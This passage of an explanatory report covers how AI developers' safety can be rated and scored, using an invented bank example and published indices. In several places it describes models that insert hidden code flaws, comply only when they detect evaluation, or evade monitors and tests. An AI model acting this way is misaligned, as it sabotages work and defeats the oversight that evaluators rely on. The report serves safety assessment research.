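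The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. The details of the New York law come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and those of the Illinois audits come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

None of these records is a single safety score, and none of the four regimes requires a company to produce one. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions as background and told them not to treat it as a marking scheme.

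The laws will change which items are worth coding. Once every large developer has to publish a framework, coding whether a framework exists will no longer distinguish between them. The Illinois audits could be much more informative, because they might let coders move items from "published commitment" to "audited practice". Records that go only to a regulator are less useful to outsiders, who would still have to code the underlying practice as unknown.

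California can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating the company's own framework. The threat of a fine makes a promise more credible while the promise is in force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to write more vaguely. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

### The missing link to harm

Even perfect coding would not solve the largest problem, which is that few governance practices have a measured effect on harm. Stelling and colleagues suggest that raising the median framework to the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, but they acknowledge that this assumes a correlation between framework quality and risk reduction. Mushkani states that the AIPI does not measure risk directly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects more than 2,200 proposed measures from 47 frameworks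 and classifies them by who should act, when and against which risk. It is a good source of codebook items, but a measure's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

Such effects are hard to estimate because the worst harms are rare or have never happened, and there are few companies to compare. With twelve companies, a correlation between framework scores and some measure of harm would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Companies also tend to adopt many practices at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one practice.

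A simple comparison could even give the reverse of the true result, because the companies with the most detailed frameworks also build some of the most capable models, and companies that report honestly appear to have more incidents. The AIPI sensibly does not penalise disclosed incidents, but this means incident counts can't easily serve as the missing measure of harm.

Researchers can make more progress on practices whose immediate results they can test. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of its models' actions caught a model that had been trained to insert flaws into code and that the company's alignment audit had missed. Repeated trials could produce a detection rate, though a single success can't provide an effect size. A similar trial is much harder to imagine for a board-level risk committee.

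Until such estimates exist, the bank can't use the scores to work out how many fewer harmful payments to expect from A, which scores 90, than from a developer that scores 50.

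## Expressing the three kinds of evidence in the same terms

The bank in the invented example now has three results for each developer, each in a different unit: an upper bound on the rate of harmful actions, a probe result with a likelihood ratio, and a share of practices met. Combining them requires converting them into a common unit. The main candidates are a scale from 0 to 100, the probability of a stated hypothesis, and expected harm.

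### A scale from 0 to 100

An assessor can put any result on a scale by choosing a rule that gives better results higher numbers. For behaviour, the rule could be 100 minus ten times the upper bound in percent, which gives A 90 for its bound of 1.0% and B 61 for its bound of 3.9%. For governance, the score could be the percentage of practices met, which is 90 for A and 50 for B.

Interpretability evidence needs an extra assumption. Suppose the score is 100 times one minus the probability that the model has a hidden harmful objective. To get that probability from a probe result, the assessor also needs a prior, the probability before seeing the result. With a prior of 10% and the probe's invented error rates, A's probability after the alarm is 64%, for a score of 36, while B, which triggered no alarm, has a probability of about 2% and a score of 98.

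Other formulas would be about as easy to defend as these. The alternative rules in the table use the share of trials without a harmful action, a prior of 1%, and the known-only governance score.

| Invented data | A | B | A, alternative rule | B, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 90 | 61 | 100 | 98 |
| Interpretability | 36 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
| Governance | 90 | 50 | 90 | 83 |

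Under the first set of rules, A leads by 29 points on behaviour and trails by 62 on interpretability. Under the alternative rules, the same evidence gives gaps of 2 and 14 points.

Differences this large also occur with real data. Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, assessed a model that predicts the salary growth of bank employees. Its accuracy was 0.40 on a measure that compares the predicted numbers with the real ones, but 0.89 on one that only checks whether the model ranks employees correctly. To test robustness, they swapped the highest and lowest 5% of the input data and compared the predictions before and after. The model scored 0.04 on the first measure and 0.76 on the second, so it could seem very fragile or fairly robust depending on which score a reader saw.

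A common scale also implies trade-offs between the kinds of evidence that nobody has argued for. Under the first set of rules, ten points can represent one more governance practice, a fall of one percentage point in the bound on harmful actions, or a fall of ten percentage points in the probability of a hidden harmful objective. If someone adds up the scores with equal weights, publishing a whistleblowing policy can cancel out a ten-percentage-point rise in the probability that the model has such an objective.

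The behaviour score also mixes up how the model behaved with how much the assessor tested it. The same model with a clean record would score 5 after 30 trials, 90 after 300 and 99 after 3,000.

### The probability of a hidden objective

Probability leaves the assessor less freedom. Once the hypothesis is fixed, here that the model has a hidden harmful objective, there is a standard rule for updating on each finding. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

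new odds = old odds × *P*(finding | hidden objective) / *P*(finding | no hidden objective)

A prior of 10% is odds of 1/9. Suppose a model with a hidden objective would get through the behavioural tests without a harmful action 70% of the time, and an honest model always would. For A, the two updates are:

after the alarm: 1/9 × 0.80/0.05 ≈ 1.78, or 64%

after the clean record: 1.78 × 0.70/1.00 ≈ 1.24, or 55%

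The clean record scores 90 out of 100 on the scale but lowers the probability by only nine percentage points. This is reasonable because most models with a hidden objective would have produced the same record.

The result depends heavily on the prior, which is the hardest input to justify because nobody knows how often hidden objectives arise in ordinary training. The same two findings would leave A at 10% with a prior of 1%, and at 83% with a prior of 30%. An assessor can reduce this problem by also publishing the findings' combined likelihood ratio, which is 11.2 whatever the prior, so that readers can apply their own priors.

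Honest models also make mistakes, so the assessor has to estimate how often they fail the tests. Assuming that they never fail would make B's six harmful actions proof of a hidden objective, even if the probe found no sign of one. If 10% of honest models and 30% of models with a hidden objective would fail, the probability that B has a hidden objective rises from 2.3% to 6.6%.

Even then, the number leaves out B's most obvious problem. A model that loses customers' money by mistake may have no hidden objective, so it gets a reassuringly low probability of having one. A second hypothesis about accidents would cover this, but the bank would then have two numbers instead of one.

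Governance evidence is very difficult to express as a likelihood ratio. Unless someone has measured how a whistleblowing policy affects models' objectives, the policy's likelihood ratio is unknown, though probably close to 1.

Governance would count for more if the common term were confidence in a decision, as in *The AI Evaluability Gap*. The paper compares this confidence to "guilty beyond reasonable doubt", which is a standard for the evidence and not the probability that the defendant did it. It requires rules for combining and updating evidence, and requires that an outsider can reconstruct the confidence. It leaves the choice of formula to whoever applies it, so the bank would have to choose one before calculating a figure for A.

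### When a second test adds nothing

Suppose A's model now passes a second behavioural test suite, which a model with a hidden objective would also pass 70% of the time. If the two results are independent for such models, the assessor can multiply by 0.70 again, and A's probability falls from 55% to 47%.

But the model may pass because it recognises the tests. If a model with a hidden objective always recognises both suites or neither, then one that passed the first will also pass the second. The multiplier is then 1, and the probability stays at 55%. The multiplier depends on the chance that such a model passes the second suite given that it passed the first. If that chance were 85%, the probability would fall to 51%.

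*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If an aligned model and a model that complies only under evaluation would produce every result with the same probability, the likelihood ratio of any result is 1, so more results of the same kind can't separate them. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation, but behaved differently when the same intention was only implicit.

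The proof applies only where the model can detect a difference between the tests and ordinary use. Testing is still useful, since a failed test reveals a fault. But the proof is a good reason to add interpretability evidence, because a probe might distinguish two models whose outputs are identical.

The probe and test results might also depend on each other. The models that recognise tests may be the same ones that set off the probe, because both involve concealment. Given the invented rates, between 50% and 70% of models with a hidden objective must both set off the probe and pass the tests, so A's probability is between 53% and 61%. For A, this uncertainty matters much less than the choice of prior.

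### Expected harm

Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome times its likelihood, added up over all outcomes. Behavioural rates are easy to convert into expected harm. If B's 2% rate carries over to the bank's 10,000 payments a day, and each harmful action costs $20 on average, the expected harm is $4,000 a day. This total now includes harm caused by clumsiness, as it should.

Governance can enter as the chance that someone catches a failure before it does damage. If A's practices would catch a hidden objective 90% of the time, then the probability that A's model has one and nobody catches it is

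0.55 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.055

or 5.5%. If the damage in that case would be $10 million, the expected harm is $550,000.

This is the only one of the three translations in which governance changes the result for a clear reason, but the 90% is a guess with no measurements to support it. Assuming 50% instead would give a result of 28%, and assuming 99% would give about 0.6%. A's governance score also happens to be 90, but it can't be used for this figure because it measures the share of recommended practices A follows, not the share of failures those practices catch.

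The multiplication also requires the chance of catching the failure to be estimated for models that have already passed the tests, because a model that can recognise a test may also be good at avoiding monitors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time and are no better than one.

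Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses. The comparison did not include safety testing or governance controls, but Dung and Mai considered these promising additional layers because they work so differently from those techniques. That is some reason to hope that A's practices would catch what its tests missed, though it doesn't provide a number.

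Calculating expected harm also requires a common unit for different kinds of damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a single five-point severity scale. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Treating the death and dollar thresholds as equal implies a value of $100,000 per death. The lower "substantial" level has limits of 99 casualties and $100 million, which implies about $1 million per casualty. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

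Saeri and colleagues' expert panel estimated an average 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in that average, so individual estimates could vary much more. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

The period over which risk is measured also matters. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look low-risk if "probability" means the chance of harm in one interaction and high-risk if it means the chance of any harm during a year. For example, if a system handles 10,000 payments a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 97%.

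### From benchmark scores to dollars

SaferAI has made some of the most detailed attempts to calculate expected harm from AI test results. Its pilot covered one step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. Professional forecasters had estimated the chance of this without a model's help at 25%.

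The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one the model could solve. They put the chance at 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

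These figures come from only five experts. The researchers invited 20, of whom seven answered every question, and then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining five worked in two groups, which disagreed sharply. For the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group thought a model able to solve such a puzzle would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought real malware development was too messy for puzzles to reveal much about it.

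The discussions may have made the groups look more certain than they should have been. One member of the first group started at 40% and moved to 55% after hearing the others. Three similar answers reached this way are not independent findings. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and argue that building more puzzles of the same kind won't close it.

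The full method appears in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A companion report, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, the calculation is

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

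The researchers first estimate every factor for a world without AI, using historical data and a specialist's review. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench or from a second benchmark of real software flaws. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their answers and estimate again, a procedure called a Delphi study. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from each expert's ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of annual damage in dollars.

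To check whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but one reviewer's response is little evidence that reviewers would notice errors that look plausible.

Suitable experts were again scarce. The team approached 43 and recruited nine, who covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. That scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so an expert who answered everything gave 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts.

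### Where the estimates diverge

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 1.

Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but others hardly widened theirs. The correlation between the width of a range and the estimate's distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. Experts who notice that they are outliers should perhaps give wider ranges.

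The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the factors, an estimator who was 70% lower on all three quantities would arrive at a total about 37 times smaller. In the scenario that both groups estimated, their figures for how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

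For seven of the nine scenarios, the calculations showed that the AI of October 2025 increased expected harm. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, they showed a decrease. The language model's written reasons suggested that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they calculate the average as

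(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest values come from fitting a curve to the expert's range. Suppose the best guess for damage is $10 million. With limits of $5 million and $100 million, the average is about $24 million. With limits of $5 million and $15 million, it is $10 million. The language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, so expected harm could fall by half or more just because the estimator sounded more certain.

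Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which stage of an attack to defend first. They also warn that their method may handle rare, extreme losses badly, and that a decision-maker might prefer to know the probability of losing more than a given amount.

These models also convert only one of the three kinds of evidence, since they use behavioural benchmarks and no interpretability findings. They leave out safeguards by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. For the bank, someone would have to measure that chance, which is the same difficulty as with the guessed 90%.

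### Several models instead of one

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of them SaferAI researchers, report on a workshop of 22 experts. They attribute the heavy use of expert judgement partly to evaluations that don't measure what risk models need. They also consider it circular to use language models as experts, because the systems producing the estimates belong to the same family as the systems being assessed.

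Dependence is a problem here too, because most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. A risk model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, or 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. SaferAI partly addresses this by asking for each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, and by tying the steps to benchmark scores.

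An alternative approach uses a larger Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to estimate whether a threat crosses a threshold that calls for action. The network can include defences and controls, so governance evidence would fit naturally. But the number of probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024, one for each combination, and experts would have to supply most of them.

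Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still show that the same precaution would reduce it most. If investigating A's alarm looked better than running another test suite under every reasonable prior and catch rate, the bank could investigate without settling whether the risk is 5.5% or 28%. The agreement would be much weaker evidence if the numbers in all the models came from the same few experts.

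## Weighting and adding up the evidence

Each developer in the invented example now has three scores out of 100. A has 90 for behaviour, 36 for interpretability and 90 for governance, while B has 61, 98 and 50. The best-known guide to turning such scores into one number is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who rank countries on qualities such as innovation. It recommends ten steps:

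1. Define what the index measures.
2. Select the data.
3. Fill in missing values.
4. Study how the indicators relate to each other.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how far the result depends on the earlier choices.
8. Return to the individual indicators to see what drives the result.
9. Compare the index with other measures.
10. Present the results.

The OECD regards weights as value judgements. It accepts that nobody can choose them, or the rule for combining scores, purely objectively, but it expects the builders of an index to explain their choices. These choices determine whether A or B scores higher.

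### How much a good score can make up for a bad one

Compensation is the offsetting of a bad result on one indicator by a good result on another. Three common rules allow different amounts of it:

| Invented data | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)/3 | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| Geometric mean | (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)^(1/3) | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Lowest score | min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 36 | 50 |

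In a simple average, a point gained on governance fully compensates for a point lost on interpretability, and the same is true of any other pair of components. The OECD gives the example of a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although conditions in the two countries would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

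The geometric mean allows less compensation because it depends on percentage changes, and a point is a larger percentage of a low score. Raising A's interpretability score from 36 to 46 would add 5.6 points to its geometric mean, while raising its behaviour score from 90 to 100 would add 2.4. A developer graded this way has more reason to improve its lowest score.

The lowest-score rule prevents a high score from offsetting a low one, but it relies heavily on the common scale. B ranks ahead because its 50 for governance is higher than A's 36 for interpretability. That comparison makes sense only if meeting half of a list of practices is better than having a 64% probability of a hidden harmful objective. The rule also ignores all the other evidence, so doubling A's number of clean trials would not raise its overall score.

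The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean can change rankings in practice. The OECD recalculated the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index, for 23 countries with equal weights. South Korea came 5th with the arithmetic mean and 16th with the geometric mean. It had many patents but scored much lower than the other leading countries for internet use and royalties.

### Weights and real influence

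A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Doubling one weight relative to the other two gives these results:

| Invented data | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| Behaviour doubled | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Interpretability doubled | 63.0 | 76.8 |
| Governance doubled | 76.5 | 64.8 |

The weights in an average determine how much of one score makes up for a loss in another, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. If interpretability has twice the weight of behaviour, one point of interpretability is worth two points of behaviour. If behaviour and governance share the remaining weight equally, A stays ahead only while interpretability has less than about 36% of the total. Equal weights give it 33%, so A's lead depends on a difference of about three percentage points, which few assessors could defend.

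Even "equal weights" can mean several things. If the assessor gave equal weight to the behaviour score, the interpretability score and each of the ten governance practices, A would get 85.5 and B 54.9. Governance would then have ten twelfths of the weight simply because someone had divided it into more items.

One way to choose weights is to give each expert 100 points to distribute among the indicators. The OECD warns that experts' answers tend to become inconsistent with more than ten indicators, and that experts may give points to whatever they think most needs attention, which isn't necessarily what matters most.

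An indicator's weight does not show how much it affects the ranking, because that also depends on how much the scores differ. A's lead in the equal-weight average consists of

29/3 − 62/3 + 40/3 ≈ 9.7 − 20.7 + 13.3 = 2.3

Interpretability therefore affects the result about twice as much as behaviour, although both have the same weight. If every developer met nine out of ten governance practices, governance would have no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight.

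When an index covers many developers, correlations between indicators also affect how much each one influences the score. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final score. Even if the dean rescaled the scores to equal variances, a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration would give teaching nearly three times as much influence as publications, because teaching would move the total together with administration. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes building indices in which correlations do not alter the weights in this way. If a safety index gave equal weight to two similar refusal benchmarks and one probe, each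 benchmark would likewise have more influence than the probe, even after rescaling.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if someone could hold that indicator fixed:

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*y* | *xᵢ*]) / Var(*y*)

Here *y* is the index and *xᵢ* the indicator. In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators each had a weight of two sevenths, but holding one fixed would have reduced the index's variance by 67%, and holding the other fixed by 9%. By contrast, the weights in the 2009 Human Development Index ranged from 11% to 33%, but its four indicators had roughly equal influence because they were strongly correlated.

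Adjusting the weights often can't give each indicator its intended influence. When researchers looked for weights that would, four of the five indices they tried needed at least one negative weight, which means a country would lose points by improving on that indicator. Builders of a safety index should therefore publish each indicator's measured influence next to its weight.

### Missing practices in the total

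B's governance score of 50 counts its four unknown practices as absent. Excluding them raises that score to 83 and B's equal-weight average to 80.7, well ahead of A's 72.0. Leaving them out gives the same result as assuming that B meets five sixths of the unknown practices, as it does of the known ones, so it is not a neutral choice.

The OECD notes that most methods for filling in missing data assume that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value. The assumption fails when high earners decline to report their income, and it would also fail if a company stayed silent about practices it lacks. No statistical test can establish whether the assumption holds.

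B would overtake A by meeting just one of the four unknown practices, since six practices out of ten would bring its average to 73.0. An assessor can account for this uncertainty with multiple imputation, which means filling the gaps many times with different plausible values. If B had an independent 50% chance of meeting each unknown practice, it would overtake A 94% of the time, falling to 34% if each chance were 10%.

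### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An assessor who doesn't trust the scores could use only the rankings. A ranks first on behaviour and governance and B ranks first on interpretability, so A wins by two to one. But if we add a third invented developer, C, with scores of 55, 70 and 95, majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. A beats B on behaviour and governance, B beats C on behaviour and interpretability, and C beats A on interpretability and governance.

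The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting method can't remove every problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that no method of combining rankings can satisfy all at once when there are more than two alternatives. The theorem is about people's preferences, but it also applies if the voters are kinds of evidence and the candidates are developers.

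| Condition | Meaning for a safety ranking |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible set of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If every kind of evidence ranks A above B, the result does too |
| Non-dictatorship | No single kind of evidence always prevails over the others |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each kind of evidence ranks those two |

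These problems are common in AI benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and length of answer on a test covering 57 subjects, and found majority cycles in 51 of them. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates independence. In 44 subjects, adding one more model reversed the order of two others. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every model already in the ranking.

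Some combined rankings can still work despite the theorem, because real measurements don't produce every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent result if the models can be put in a single order in which each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. Another option is to leave some pairs unranked, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) does for competing algorithms. An assessor who ranked one developer above another only when all the evidence agreed would leave A and B unranked.

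Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to scores on a shared scale. The equal-weight averages of C, A and B are 73.3, 72.0 and 69.7, which gives a consistent order, and adding C does not change the order of A and B. Arrow excluded information about the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scores and grades provide ways around the theorem. Averaging A's scores is one of these ways, but it assumes that ten points of behaviour can be compared with ten points of governance. Doubts about that assumption are a stronger objection to averages than the theorem is.

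The scale must also stay fixed. Many indices give the best performer 1 and the worst 0 on each indicator. With only A and B, this method gives A an average of 0.67 and B 0.33. If a newcomer scored 0 on behaviour and governance and 50 on interpretability, A would stay at 0.67 but B would rise to 0.74, because its behaviour and governance scores would no longer be the lowest.

### Requirements that nothing can offset

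The OECD recommends ruling out compensation when an index combines goals that are equally legitimate but very different. The method it describes compares countries in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each does better. With equal weights, A would beat B by two thirds to one third. The method ignores the size of each difference, so A would win by the same margin no matter how alarming its probe result was.

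With a veto, one bad enough result is enough for rejection, however good the other results are. Suppose the bank sets three requirements: an upper bound on harmful actions of at most 2%, a probability of a hidden harmful objective of at most 5% after the probe result, and at least six governance practices shown to be in place. A fails because its probability of a hidden harmful objective is 64%. B fails because its upper bound is 3.9% and it has shown only five practices. The bank would approve neither, although their averages of about 70 seem acceptable.

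The bank can state these requirements in their original units, which avoids the arbitrary conversion to a common scale. A veto may also be less sensitive to disputed assumptions than a ranking. With a prior of 1% instead of 10%, A's interpretability score rises from 36 to 86, but its probability of a hidden objective is 14%, still above the 5% limit.

Under a veto, a developer with an upper bound of 1.9% can pass while one with 2.1% fails, even though the evidence is barely enough to tell them apart. Adding vetoes also makes false alarms more likely. If the bank used ten vetoes, each with an independent 5% chance of rejecting a sound model, about 40% of sound models would fail at least one. The bank could reject fewer sound models by reserving vetoes for the worst harms and investigating each failure before rejecting a model. It could then use an average to compare the developers that pass.

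### Varying every choice at once

Changing one choice at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. The OECD instead recommends a Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer makes every uncertain choice at random, recalculates the index and repeats this many times. In such an analysis of the Technology Achievement Index, countries moved almost three places on average from their original ranks. The rule for combining scores had the largest effect by itself, while the method of rescaling had almost none. When the analysts used only weighted averages, the rankings were much more stable.

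Comparing A and B involves few enough choices that the assessor can try every combination. The assessor can score behaviour by the upper bound or by the share of harmless trials, and interpretability with a prior of 10% or 1%. There are also two ways to treat B's unknown practices, four sets of weights and three rules for combining the scores, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 96 combinations. A scores higher than B in 50 of them, or 52%.

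| Choice (invented data) | Combinations in which A is ahead |
|---|---|
| Prior of 10% | 8 of 48 |
| Prior of 1% | 42 of 48 |
| Unknown practices counted as absent | 31 of 48 |
| Unknown practices left out | 19 of 48 |
| Behaviour scored by upper bound | 30 of 48 |
| Behaviour scored by share of harmless trials | 20 of 48 |
| Average | 18 of 32 |
| Geometric mean | 16 of 32 |
| Lowest score | 16 of 32 |
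| Equal weights | 11 of 24 |
| Behaviour doubled | 13 of 24 |
| Interpretability doubled | 10 of 24 |
| Governance doubled | 16 of 24 |

The measure of influence *Sᵢ* works here too, with *y* equal to 1 when A is ahead and 0 when B is. The prior by itself accounts for about 50% of the variance in *y*, while the rule for combining scores alone accounts for less than 1%. In the OECD's analysis, by contrast, the rule mattered most and rescaling hardly mattered. One reason is that the OECD's rescaling methods only shifted or stretched the same measurements, whereas a different prior changes how much the probe's alarm lowers A's score.

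The 52% is the share of the assessor's chosen combinations in which A is ahead, not the probability that A is safer than B. It would fall to 17% if the assessor dropped the 1% prior. The bank would learn more from seeing the results for the two priors separately. A is ahead in 42 of 48 combinations with the 1% prior and in 8 of 48 with the other, so the bank's main disagreement is about how common hidden objectives are, which no set of weights can settle.

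## How published indices combine their evidence

Organisations that publish ratings have to commit to one set of choices, even though another defensible set might reverse the order, as the 96 combinations for developers A and B showed. Three indices from 2026 use very different methods. The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade companies, while Emmerson and colleagues average benchmark results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, balances refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones. None of the three indices has an indicator for a finding like the alarm from A's probe.

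### Grades from a panel

For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent nine companies a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Its staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer could decide what mattered most.

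The overall score is an average of averages:

overall score = (1/6) Σ over domains [average of the reviewers' grades in that domain]

An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A− as 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Worst domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
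| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letters are less informative than the scores because they round down. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave it 2.31 and a C+, so a fall of 0.03 looks like the loss of a grade. (The text of the new edition still calls OpenAI's result a C+ in one place.)

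Some of the ranks are also fragile. If one reviewer raised a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 1/42, or about 0.024, even if all seven reviewers had graded that domain. That is enough to swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind and Meta are 0.69 apart, so their order is much less sensitive to a single grade.

Letting reviewers choose the weights helps because an expert can notice when one piece of evidence undermines another. A formula might add points for Meta's whistleblowing policy and deduct points for suppressing dissent, as though the two were unrelated. A reviewer can conclude that the policy does little good if employees are afraid to use it. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot work out how much any indicator counted, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

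The domains have fixed, equal weights, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. One of the ten is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which is a reasonable sign of openness but weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. This was the first edition for which xAI did not return the survey. It also fell from fourth place to seventh, and some of that fall may reflect what it chose to disclose.

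Averaging also hides how badly the leaders do on existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic would drop from C+ to D+ and tie with OpenAI. Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six companies would fail, which would erase the difference between Meta and Mistral.

A stricter rule that scored each company by its worst domain would rank companies largely on their research activity, which is poor evidence about whether a particular model is safe. Existential safety is the worst domain, or tied for worst, at all nine companies, so the other 33 indicators would no longer affect the scores. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which scored above the rest only because of their research and their support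 for outside researchers.

One reviewer also criticised companies for relying on interpretability as their main technical safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention" and that focusing on a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. This is a fair objection to using interpretability to make models safe, but a much weaker one to using it as evidence in a rating, because a rating is meant to detect problems and cannot prevent them.

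The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't rate how much companies spend on protecting their models' parameters from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It concedes that by focusing on documents it may undervalue safety culture. It treats benchmark results as a floor, since they miss harms such as users' psychosis or loss of independent thinking.

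### Average and worst-case scores

The Systemic Risk Index, which Emmerson and colleagues published in September 2026, covers 18 models. It sorts 1,188 test items from its 19 benchmarks into four risks named in the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The pipeline first asks each question as published, but doesn't count the answer. It then varies the question in four ways: paraphrasing it, making it more or less formal, presenting it in another form (such as "list the steps for"), or asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, it puts the same request into a realistic work setting, with invented documents and some pressure to complete the task. The average score weights the reworded versions and the work settings equally. The worst-case score is the average of the model's lowest result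 on each item.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
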